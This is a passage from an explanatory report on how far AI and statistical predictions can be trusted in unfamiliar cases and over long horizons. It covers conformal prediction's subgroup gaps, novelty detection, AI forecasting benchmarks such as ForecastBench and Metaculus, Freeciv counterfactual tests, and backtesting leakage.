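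Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of this search. Their method takes the cases that a model has confidently put in one class and groups them by similar features and confidence. A person then gives the right answer for one case from each group. After that, the method draws more often from groups that have produced errors, but still samples the others occasionally in case they contain errors too. Statisticians call this a bandit method. With the cat and dog pictures, the search concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and sampled fewer white cats. It did better than checking pictures at random, checking those with the lowest confidence, or checking those least like the training pictures.

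Later projects built on both ideas. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* approximates a model's confident predictions with simple rules and has people look for cases that break those rules. In 2021, Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* invited the public to look for confident errors.

All these methods rely on someone who can supply the right answer on request. A reviewer can read a web page and decide whether it is hateful, but can't tell from a comatose patient's file whether the patient would have woken. Lakkaraju and colleagues also assume that the recorded facts can distinguish the errors from other cases, and say that otherwise no method could beat a blind search. That assumption fails when heart disease doesn't show on an ECG and the model and the search have only the ECG.

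### Novelty detection

A novelty detector measures how far a new case lies from the training cases and flags it as unfamiliar when the distance passes some limit. This does not require knowing the case's outcome. ITU's *Can AI be made trustworthy?* reports a talk in which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recommended this approach for problems such as a self-driving car trained on European roads meeting a kangaroo in Australia. In 2021 he gave AI systems a B for detecting anomalies and failing grades for explaining them and improvising a response.

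The method works only if unfamiliar cases look unfamiliar in the measurements the detector uses. A white dog may resemble the white cats in the training pictures more than a black dog does. A detector that checked only air pressure could have treated Hurricane Lee as ordinary, since the training data included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics. No detector could flag the jailed defendants in the bail example, because their files were identical to those of the released defendants, even though the jailed ones were much riskier.

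Models also often avoid serious errors on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 10,000 families as unusual, and the model's prediction is badly wrong for ten of them. Staff would have to review 20 families for each serious error they caught. This may be worth doing, but staff may stop reading the flags carefully after a run of false alarms.

### Disagreement among models

If many models fit the training data equally well, a developer can train several and see where they disagree. In one of D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, 50 copies of an image program differed only in their random starting numbers. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test photographs and 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of this increase came from the types of object shown, since two copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs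 of the same types.

*Toward Clinically Useful AI* applies this idea to GRACE, a score that estimates a patient's risk after a heart attack or similar emergency. The researchers built a second model from the same data and ranked other patients by how much the two predictions differed. The GRACE score was little better than random guessing for the 1% of patients whose predictions differed most, but remained accurate for the rest. The researchers concluded that the original data included too few patients like these, and that doctors should not use the score for such patients. The method needs only summary statistics from the original data, so a hospital could add a warning to a score it already uses.

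Agreement between models is less informative. Fifty programs trained only on black dogs and white cats could all rely on colour and agree that a white dog is a cat. In the contest to predict how American children's lives would turn out, the 160 teams' predictions were closer to each other than to what actually happened.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show that it can be added to any model. The developer sets aside n cases with known outcomes, called calibration cases, that the model has not seen in training. If α is the acceptable error rate and C(X) is the set of answers for a new case X with true outcome Y, then

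1 − α ≤ P(Y is in C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration patients and wants sets of diagnoses that contain the right one 90% of the time. It gives each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so the score is high when the model was badly wrong. The hospital then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

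| Diagnosis | Model's probability for patient A | Model's probability for patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 45% |
| Heart failure | 12% | 35% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 20% |
| **Set of diagnoses** | Pneumonia only | All three |

The doctor can see from the larger set that patient B is a doubtful case. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the set has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. The new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among theirs, and the set contains the right diagnosis whenever that score is no higher than the 90th, which is true in 90 of the places. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets are too large to be useful.

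The guarantee applies to the average over all patients. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients have a rare disease to which the model never gives more than 1%. The calibration data will contain about five such patients, and their scores will be among the nine that lie above the cut-off. The hospital could then see these results:

| Patients | Number | Set contains the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 950 | 900 (95%) |
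| Rare disease | 50 | 0 (0%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **900 (90%)** |

The hospital has met its 90% target but missed the rare disease every time. Patient A's short set looks confident, but it would be wrong if A had that disease. This can happen to any group that makes up less than a tenth of cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found a milder version of the problem in photographs of skin. The sets contained the right answer too often for ordinary moles and too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, even though overall coverage was on target.

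Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would develop, looking at high-risk groups in 68 combinations of patient group, model and target. In 57 of them, forecasts from standard methods were right less often than promised for the high-risk group, though they met the promised rate overall. In one dataset, for example, forecasts meant to be right 90% of the time were right 83% of the time for patients with the most severe symptoms.

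The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but a small group may have too few outcomes. If a group has four calibration patients, the error for a fifth is as likely as any of the others to be the largest, so a range just wide enough for the largest error seen so far will be too narrow one time in five. In general, n patients allow coverage of at most n/(n + 1), so a 90% guarantee needs at least nine outcomes from the group and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. With fewer, the textbook method gives an infinitely wide range, which meets the guarantee but is useless. When Zhong and colleagues used the largest error instead, ranges with a 95% target were right only 58% of the time for people with two copies of a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

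They restored the promised coverage for nearly all the high-risk groups by reusing calibration data more efficiently and widening the ranges, sometimes to about twice the usual width. Their approach requires someone to name the groups in advance. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need predefined groups. It also reports that tailoring the calibration to each individual often produces much larger and less stable prediction sets. No method can guarantee the coverage for every kind of patient without further assumptions.

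The proof also assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that this fails when new cases come from a different source. A court that calibrates a model on released defendants gets no guarantee for those its judges would jail. If a hospital calibrates a model on patients whose life support it withdrew, the guarantee covers how often the model predicts the recorded deaths, not who could have lived. Nuclear warning systems have no cases of a real attack to calibrate on.

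### Do experts notice what they don't understand?

Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a sign of real expertise. A fire officer showed this ability when he pulled his crew out before the floor collapsed. They also explain how experts who can do this may still be poor judges of when their confidence is justified. Experts notice an anomaly by comparing the situation with familiar patterns, but to tell a sound intuition from a faulty one they would have to know where it came from, and people usually don't.

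The evidence that experts can recognise cases they do not understand is thin. Kahneman and Klein cite two books in which doctors describe colleagues who realised that a case fitted no familiar category and searched for the true diagnosis. These stories omit the anomalies that doctors missed and the ordinary cases that they investigated unnecessarily. Without those figures, nobody can compare doctors with a novelty detector. Experts also make confident errors. In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

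Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse questions outside their competence. These professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get good feedback on some short-term judgements, and their confidence can carry over to long-term judgements, where they get very little feedback. So experts may recognise their limits best in fields where outcomes would reveal those limits anyway.

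Some ability to recognise poorly understood cases remains even when feedback is sparse. A social worker who has visited 500 homes knows what is usual, even if she never learns how the children fared, and may notice something odd about the next home. She can't have learned whether that oddity means danger, though, so her observation is a good reason to find out more but a weak basis for a prediction.

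Some organisations routinely look for anomalies. Dietterich points to research by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts on air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, who treat each near miss as a symptom of a possible failure and investigate it, usually in a team with varied expertise. In operating theatres and cockpits, people other than the chief surgeon or pilot can also point out a danger.

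Klein's premortem applies the same attitude to a plan before it starts. The team describes the plan and imagines that it has ended in disaster. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and the group hears each list, starting with the leader's. The exercise is based on research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. It also lets them voice doubts that might seem disloyal once the organisation has committed to the plan. An agency about to adopt a risk model could imagine that a child with a low score has died, and someone might point out that the files contain nothing about families who have just moved to the county. Kahneman and Klein recommend the method but report no trial of whether it prevents failures, and it can reveal only the risks that someone on the team can think of.

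### Simple rules for an unstable world

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people should often use a simpler model when the world may change in unforeseen ways. His stable-world principle, which he states in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a Behavioral Scientist extract from a 2022 book, is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. Under uncertainty, simple rules can do better because they rely less on a past that may not repeat itself.

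His main example is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. Google's engineers chose 45 search terms from about 50 million. The system worked well at first but missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, because it was built on data in which flu came in winter. The engineers responded by increasing the number of terms to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, partly because healthy people were searching out of curiosity. Google closed the service in 2015.

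In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Officials often revise their weekly figures later, and a forecaster would have had only the first version. In the weeks for which those first figures survive, using them gives average errors of 0.27 points for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

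The rule did not predict the start of the swine flu outbreak either, but it caught up as each new figure arrived. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the rule succeeds because it adapts, not because it is simple. Predicting the long-run average every week would be just as simple but would never catch up, and a complex model can also adapt if its designers build it to. Castle adds that the rule fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, it predicts half the true number each time. Gigerenzer's group responded in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* with a second rule that takes account of the latest trend.

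Castle's explanation fits the evidence better, and it limits what the flu result can show about sparse feedback. The rule can adapt only because last week's outcome is available. An agency predicting harm to children over ten years has no such recent outcome to use. Applied to nuclear war, the rule would predict none each year because there was none the year before. It would have been right every year since 1945, but it would give no warning before a war.

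Some simple rules need less recent feedback. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe one that expects a customer to buy again only if the last purchase was within nine months. It made fewer errors than a statistical model for an airline (23% against 27%) and a clothing firm (17% against 25%), and tied for a music retailer. Managers had supplied the nine-month limit from experience, but customers' purchases had shown them whether such limits worked. Even without feedback, people can recognise a case like Professor Glotz's broken leg because they can see what a simple rule leaves out, which they could not do with 160 secret search terms.

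### Can general AI models reason about new cases?

Gigerenzer applies his principle to every algorithm that uses the past to predict an uncertain future. General language models are a harder case for it than Google Flu Trends, because they can reason about a situation as well as compare it with earlier ones. A language model has learned about kangaroos from text and can work out how one might behave in front of a car, whereas a program that covers only European road users has no category for the animal. It can also conclude that Professor Glotz will probably stay at home with a broken leg, without any record of his previous broken legs. The AI forecasters that matched top human forecasters in 2026 had to predict particular events that had never happened before.

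This ability should reduce errors caused by missing categories if the relevant knowledge is written down somewhere, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. For example, if doctors have always withdrawn life support after a certain test result, the medical literature may contain the same mistaken pessimism as the hospital's records, and a model that reasons well from that literature will reach the same conclusion.

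A system may reason well about new cases and still fail to recognise its own mistakes. A good average score is weak evidence that it can recognise them, because one wrong answer given with 100% confidence among 1,000 adds only 0.001 to a forecaster's Brier score. It is better to check only the answers given with near certainty. If about 300 of these contained no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. To support relying on the system in unusual cases, those 300 answers would themselves have to concern unusual cases with known outcomes.

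A standard test also doesn't show which shortcuts a language model uses. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting numbers. All of them scored between 83% and 85% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores varied much more on sentences designed so that common shortcuts would fail. BERT is much smaller and weaker than the models of 2026, so its results are little guide to how much those models vary, but developers would still need the harder test to detect any such variation.

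Unlike a risk score, a language model can give a specific reason for doubt. It might flag that a file does not record whether anyone spoke to the child alone, or that two doctors' notes contradict each other. Staff can check this immediately by reading the file. An agency could also test this ability without waiting for outcomes, by removing an important fact from some files, adding a contradiction to others, and counting how often the model detects the change. The test would measure only how well the model detects the kinds of problem that staff thought to create.

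## Does AI forecasting skill carry over to questions that cannot be scored soon?

Removing facts from a file can test whether a language model detects the gap, but not whether its probabilities are accurate. The best evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting contests, where AI systems have matched top human forecasters. Nearly all the questions in these contests had answers within a few months. A minister who wants to know a new law's effects by 2050 has to decide how much to rely on that record for a very different kind of question.

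### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is a continuing test that asks AI systems for the probability of events that have not happened yet. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. FRI added that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

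In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Metaculus is a website where people compete to forecast events, and the Cup's questions ranged from the price of oil to the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning program's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck matters, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

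Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best AI programs. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the programs can't copy them. Metaculus reported that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the summer gap at 0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual program.

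### How an AI forecaster works

Most of these systems are general language models inside software that structures their research. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability.

A human forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen argues in Telling the Future (2026) that AI's research makes up for much of what it lacks in judgement. A system can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

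Many developers also correct a system's final probabilities. If events that the system rated at 90% have happened only 80% of the time, the software lowers its future 90% forecasts. Metaculus (2026) found that this type of correction improved programs' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But the correction has to be based on forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has a collection of scored AI forecasts made 25 years ahead.

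### How ForecastBench keeps score

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices. On these, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters by July 2026. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where the current price or crowd forecast serves as a probability. FRI considers these "market questions" a better test of judgement, because many are about one-off events.

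A forecaster who gets easy questions will have a low Brier score, so ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their market questions and the market scored 0.100, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.017. Forecasters can see a market price when they answer, but it is ten days older than the one used for scoring.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying that older price. The table uses ForecastBench's published index, on which higher is better.

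| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Copying the market's forecasts would beat most of the field, since 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters did clearly better than the market when each entry was tested on its own, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus thinks that correction is too harsh for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

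### What the critics say

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. However, most of the paper's objections can be checked against other people's data.

Good Judgment objects that FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, from individuals who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. FRI accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Metaculus's contests answer much of this objection because they compare current AI systems with a team of professionals on the same new questions. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier finding that the professionals led by a large margin, but that margin had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

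Another objection is that AI systems may be repeating market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on past US interest-rate decisions, it only matched the market, and its explanations cited market data. Dominus replies that the superforecasters saw prices too, and that copying alone would not have produced Cassi's score.

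Even if the best systems add some information beyond the market price, this objection matters for questions that resolve slowly, because events 25 years away seldom have an active market. Without a market price, ForecastBench's own models did little better than a constant forecast of 50%. That result exaggerates how much the models depend on prices, since they also had no access to news.

Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to answer. One of the "market questions" was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. Dominus found that half the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled. Success on such questions is weak evidence of skill on the data-poor problems that governments and companies bring to forecasters.

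### Is forecasting a single skill?

Forecasting skill might carry over to slow questions because it consists largely of general habits, such as looking up how often similar things have happened, splitting a problem into parts and considering how each side could be wrong. Developers can train an AI in these habits on thousands of quickly scored questions, and the AI can then use them on slow ones. There is some evidence that skill extends to longer-range forecasts. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

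AI systems also give sensible-looking answers to questions that take years to resolve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports forecasts of whether the US rate of colds and similar infections will halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is some evidence that the reasoning is sound, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040.

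One argument against transfer is that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and poor at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An AI system may likewise be good at questions about the next three months, when most things stay as they are, but poor at questions about change over decades.

A small error on short questions can also become a large error on long ones. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. Over three months the true chance is about 0.5% and the forecaster says 0.25%. No realistic number of quarterly outcomes would reveal the mistake, but over 25 years the true chance is 40% and the forecaster says 22%.

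These differences matter more for some types of question than for others. Questions about what would happen under some condition raise a problem even when the answer is only months away.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that FRI had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Experts at FRI thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually, and they were preparing a new test.

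A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 1.5% chance, a researcher needs about 67 such questions to expect one score. The scored forecasts are also an unrepresentative sample, as in bail decisions, because they include only those whose conditions came true.

### Causal forecasts

People who ask conditional questions usually want to know about causes, but FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows that a conditional forecast can be a very poor guide to them. A member of the company asked Claude Opus 5, a general language model, for the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion. Its estimates were 62% if US lawmakers paused the training of advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if they did not. The first estimate was higher because the model had reasoned that lawmakers would pass a pause only after some great shock,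 and that the same shock would probably do the damage. A politician might misread the estimates as evidence that a pause would cause disasters.

The invented figures below show how this can happen when a pause has no effect at all. They describe 10,000 possible futures.

| | Disasters with a pause | Disasters without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| A shock occurs | 90 of 120 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| No shock occurs | 3 of 30 (10%) | 977 of 9,770 (10%) |
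| **All futures** | **93 of 150 (62%)** | **1,037 of 9,850 (11%)** |

In each of the first two rows, the pause makes no difference. It looks dangerous in the last row because most pauses follow a shock. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by comparing futures that are alike except for the pause. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to consider but feasible for an AI. The method fails if the list of factors leaves out one that matters, just as a model of bail decisions fails if the judge acted on something missing from the file.

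FutureSearch sells a simpler approach. It tells its system to imagine advising a decision maker who is about to choose, and to forecast the result of each option separately. The company says this works when one person supplies the background, will make the decision soon and can't easily reverse it. A charity's grants fit this description better than legislation does. FutureSearch bases its confidence on reading the system's reasoning, and reports no scored outcomes for these causal forecasts.

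Decisions about life support and child protection depend on causal forecasts too, but only one of the possible outcomes will ever occur.

### Replaying history in a game

Researchers can observe alternative outcomes in a game. Freeciv is a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. A researcher can save a game, change one thing, continue both versions and compare the results.

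In FRI's *ForecastBench-Sim* tests, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked what would happen later. In some trials, they changed one civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold. On average, all nine models compared made better forecasts for the altered game when they knew about the change. The forecasts could still be poor. In a check on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts and 0.360 for forecasts that took account of a new government. Lee and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations because they tested only two changes.

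A larger, independent test gives a clearer result. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, built 475 Freeciv worlds and tested eleven language models on eleven kinds of change. They also included placebos, which were changes with little or no relevant effect. They scored the predicted effects as follows:

Score = 1 − (total error in predicted effects) / (total size of actual effects)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If a gift raises a civilisation's wealth by 100 and the model predicts 250, the error is 150 and the score is 1 − 150/100 = −0.5.

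In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at −0.08. Nine others scored between −0.25 and −0.63, and one scored slightly lower. Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance but often badly misjudged their size. They changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes, so they were overreacting to being told that something had changed.

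Models that scored higher in real-world forecasting contests also tended to score higher overall in the game, which supports the idea of a general forecasting skill. But models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not reliably good at predicting the effects of a change. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting quantities in an undisturbed game, but one of the weaker ones at predicting whether a change would raise or lower them.

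Knowing how the game works made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 with extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from other games. The estimated maximum was 0.39. Nobody can write such a manual for family life or for relations between nuclear powers.

These results need some caution because both teams tested general language models, not the specialised systems that win forecasting contests. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues point out that skill at predicting them may not carry over to people who adapt. Still, this test gives officials no evidence that these models estimate the size of a policy's effect better than assuming no effect.

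### Long-range forecasts

The only direct evidence about forecasting over decades comes from people. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about things that change slowly, chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. Even so, specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. This suggests that long-range skill varies with the subject, and that general forecasting ability does not always make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. But few countries acquire nuclear weapons in 25 years, so the result depends on few events.

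Old forecasts are difficult to score even when they are precise. Open Philanthropy notes that a government agency may no longer reliably measure what someone predicted. FutureSearch's system included a similar caveat in its forecast about colds, which the US does not routinely count.

The Freeciv tests are a faster alternative to waiting for long-range questions to resolve. Lee and colleagues found that nine models had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.205 on yes-or-no questions about 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the models did worse than that on average at the two longer ranges.

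They also compared 30 models' rankings in the game with their rankings on real questions from ForecastBench. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210. With only 30 models, these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a good short-range record is a weaker guide to forecasts further ahead. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best systems of 2026 may do better.

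More capable models may even do worse on some long-range questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models on forecasts that gave a range of possible values instead of a single probability. For the strategy game Freeciv, more capable models gave better ranges 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead. On 1,339 records of measles outbreaks in US states from 1928 to 1962, more capable models also did better two weeks ahead and worse 20 weeks ahead.

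Stronger models went wrong when rapid growth later stopped. They detected the growth better than weaker ones and extended it further, so the top of their forecast range was far too high. They kept their advantage in a comparison where growth was steady, even if a crash followed. Knowing the subject helped in some cases, such as COVID-19, but not in periods of extreme inflation. One model forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s considered that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it followed the trend anyway and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

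Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. Suppose two models both give a 30% chance that an outbreak will exceed 1,000 cases, but one predicts it could reach 2,000 and the other 50,000. If only 300 people fall ill, both models get the same Brier score, even though a planner ordering hospital beds would have spent much more by relying on the second forecast. FRI planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

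### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran a tournament on threats to humanity that tested whether accuracy on near-term questions could settle a disagreement about the distant future. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast long-term dangers and nearer events, and FRI rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

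Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups disagreed about the long run, with the experts more pessimistic, especially about AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the near-term questions in its forecasting tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But the two groups had made very different forecasts for the rest of the century, and their similar accuracy over three years could not show which group to believe about the long term. Similarly, parity between AI systems and superforecasters on three-month questions does not show which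 to believe about the long term.

Both groups made the same mistakes, too. They overestimated improvements in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of that year. AI solved one within months.

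Astral Codex Ten also points to the writer Ben Todd's long list of other misses. In the Persuasion Tournament, experts missed by less than superforecasters. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the AI advances that later happened an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from people in the field. One is that these misses amount to a single piece of bad luck. If AI improves faster than expected, dozens of forecasts about mathematics, revenue and test scores go wrong together, so they count as far fewer independent errors. Forecasters who were badly wrong about 2022 to 2026 might therefore do well in the next few years.

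The other explanation is that the usual method fails in this field. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened and adjust a little. Metaculus tells its own AI programs that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most questions about the next few months, but it may mislead a system about a technology that keeps departing from its past pattern.

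The tournament figures somewhat support the second explanation, because experts came closer than general forecasters did. But this is hard to turn into a correction, because a system that gave growth trends more weight would have done better on AI and worse on the measles outbreaks. To choose between the trend and the status quo, a forecaster has to know what drives the growth and what could stop it.

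Instructions don't seem to solve the problem either. FRI's experts told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster asked to assume rapid AI progress raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what would follow from that progress. A funder who wants to know which policies would reduce the risks from AI needs that reasoning and a sound causal forecast.

### Backtesting

Backtesting could shorten the wait for outcomes. A researcher in 2026 can ask a system to forecast 2026 as if it were still 2016 and score the answer immediately, instead of asking about 2036 and waiting ten years. Developers already use backtesting on recent events to improve their systems. FutureSearch has released a set of 1,417 questions about the last three months of 2025, each with stored research pages so that a system can answer without searching the web.

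A test on past events does not measure forecasting skill if the system already knows the outcome. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. A web search may return an article from after the event, or the model may have learned the outcome from its training text. For example, a model that names Argentina as the winner of the 2022 World Cup may be recalling the result rather than forecasting it.

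To block the first leak, Ye and colleagues built a fixed archive of 18 million Reddit posts and comments and limited every search to material from before a chosen date. They dealt with the second leak by using models older than the events being forecast. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, in one case from 0.234 to 0.179. But they kept only questions on which the archive held strong evidence, and in the main test the models forecast just one day before each market closed.

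Telling a model to forget an outcome does not work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study cited by Metaculus, found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore information about an outcome and models that had no such information. Metaculus also distrusts earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because most of them came from backtests in which the outcomes may have leaked. The 2026 results on ForecastBench and in Metaculus's contests avoid this problem, since nobody knew the outcomes when the systems answered.

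Remembered outcomes are hard to detect. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. Some models that could not have known most of the answers reached an AUC of 0.64 (chance is 0.5), because strong growth was more common in some periods than in others. Six of seven modern models did significantly better than a comparison model that had seen no later text, which is good evidence that they remembered some outcomes.

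Arunkumar and colleagues could not tell whether this memory improved actual forecasts of growth. The apparent gain was a few per cent, but with 50 quarters of data they could reliably detect only gains of about 9% or more. A researcher who backtests ten-year forecasts will have far fewer independent outcomes.

### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before an event is the surest way to keep it from remembering that event. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of such models, with training text that ends in successive years from 1999 to 2024. A researcher could ask the 1999 model about 2024 and score a 25-year forecast today. In a check for leaks, the models consistently failed to name later US presidents.

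These models are weak. They learned from about one thirty-first as much text as a modern model of similar size, and an automatic judge preferred their answers to that model's at most 17% of the time. Poor forecasts for 2024 from the 1999 model could mean either that 2024 was unpredictable or that the model was not very good. Good forecasts would be more informative, because they would show that text from 1999 contained usable signs of what was coming. For this reason, He and colleagues treat their models' accuracy as a lower limit on what is predictable. When they used news to predict share prices, they estimated that at least 54% of the success of larger modern models would remain without leaks.

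A good result from a model trained only on old text would show that long-range forecasting by AI is possible for some subjects. A modern system's forecast for 2050 could still be unreliable, because that system has different abilities and starts from a different world.

The choice of questions can also leak knowledge of the future. Someone writing questions today for a model whose training text ends in 1999 will tend to ask about smartphones or a pandemic, because those turned out to matter, while a forecaster in 1999 would have had to think of them without that hindsight. Researchers could avoid this by using questions that people wrote at the time, such as those Tetlock and colleagues scored. That would require a model whose training text ended in 1997 or 1988, earlier than any in He and colleagues' series. Even then, a single event, the break-up of the Soviet Union, would decide many of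 the answers about borders.

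## Does a human reviewer make the predictions safer to rely on?

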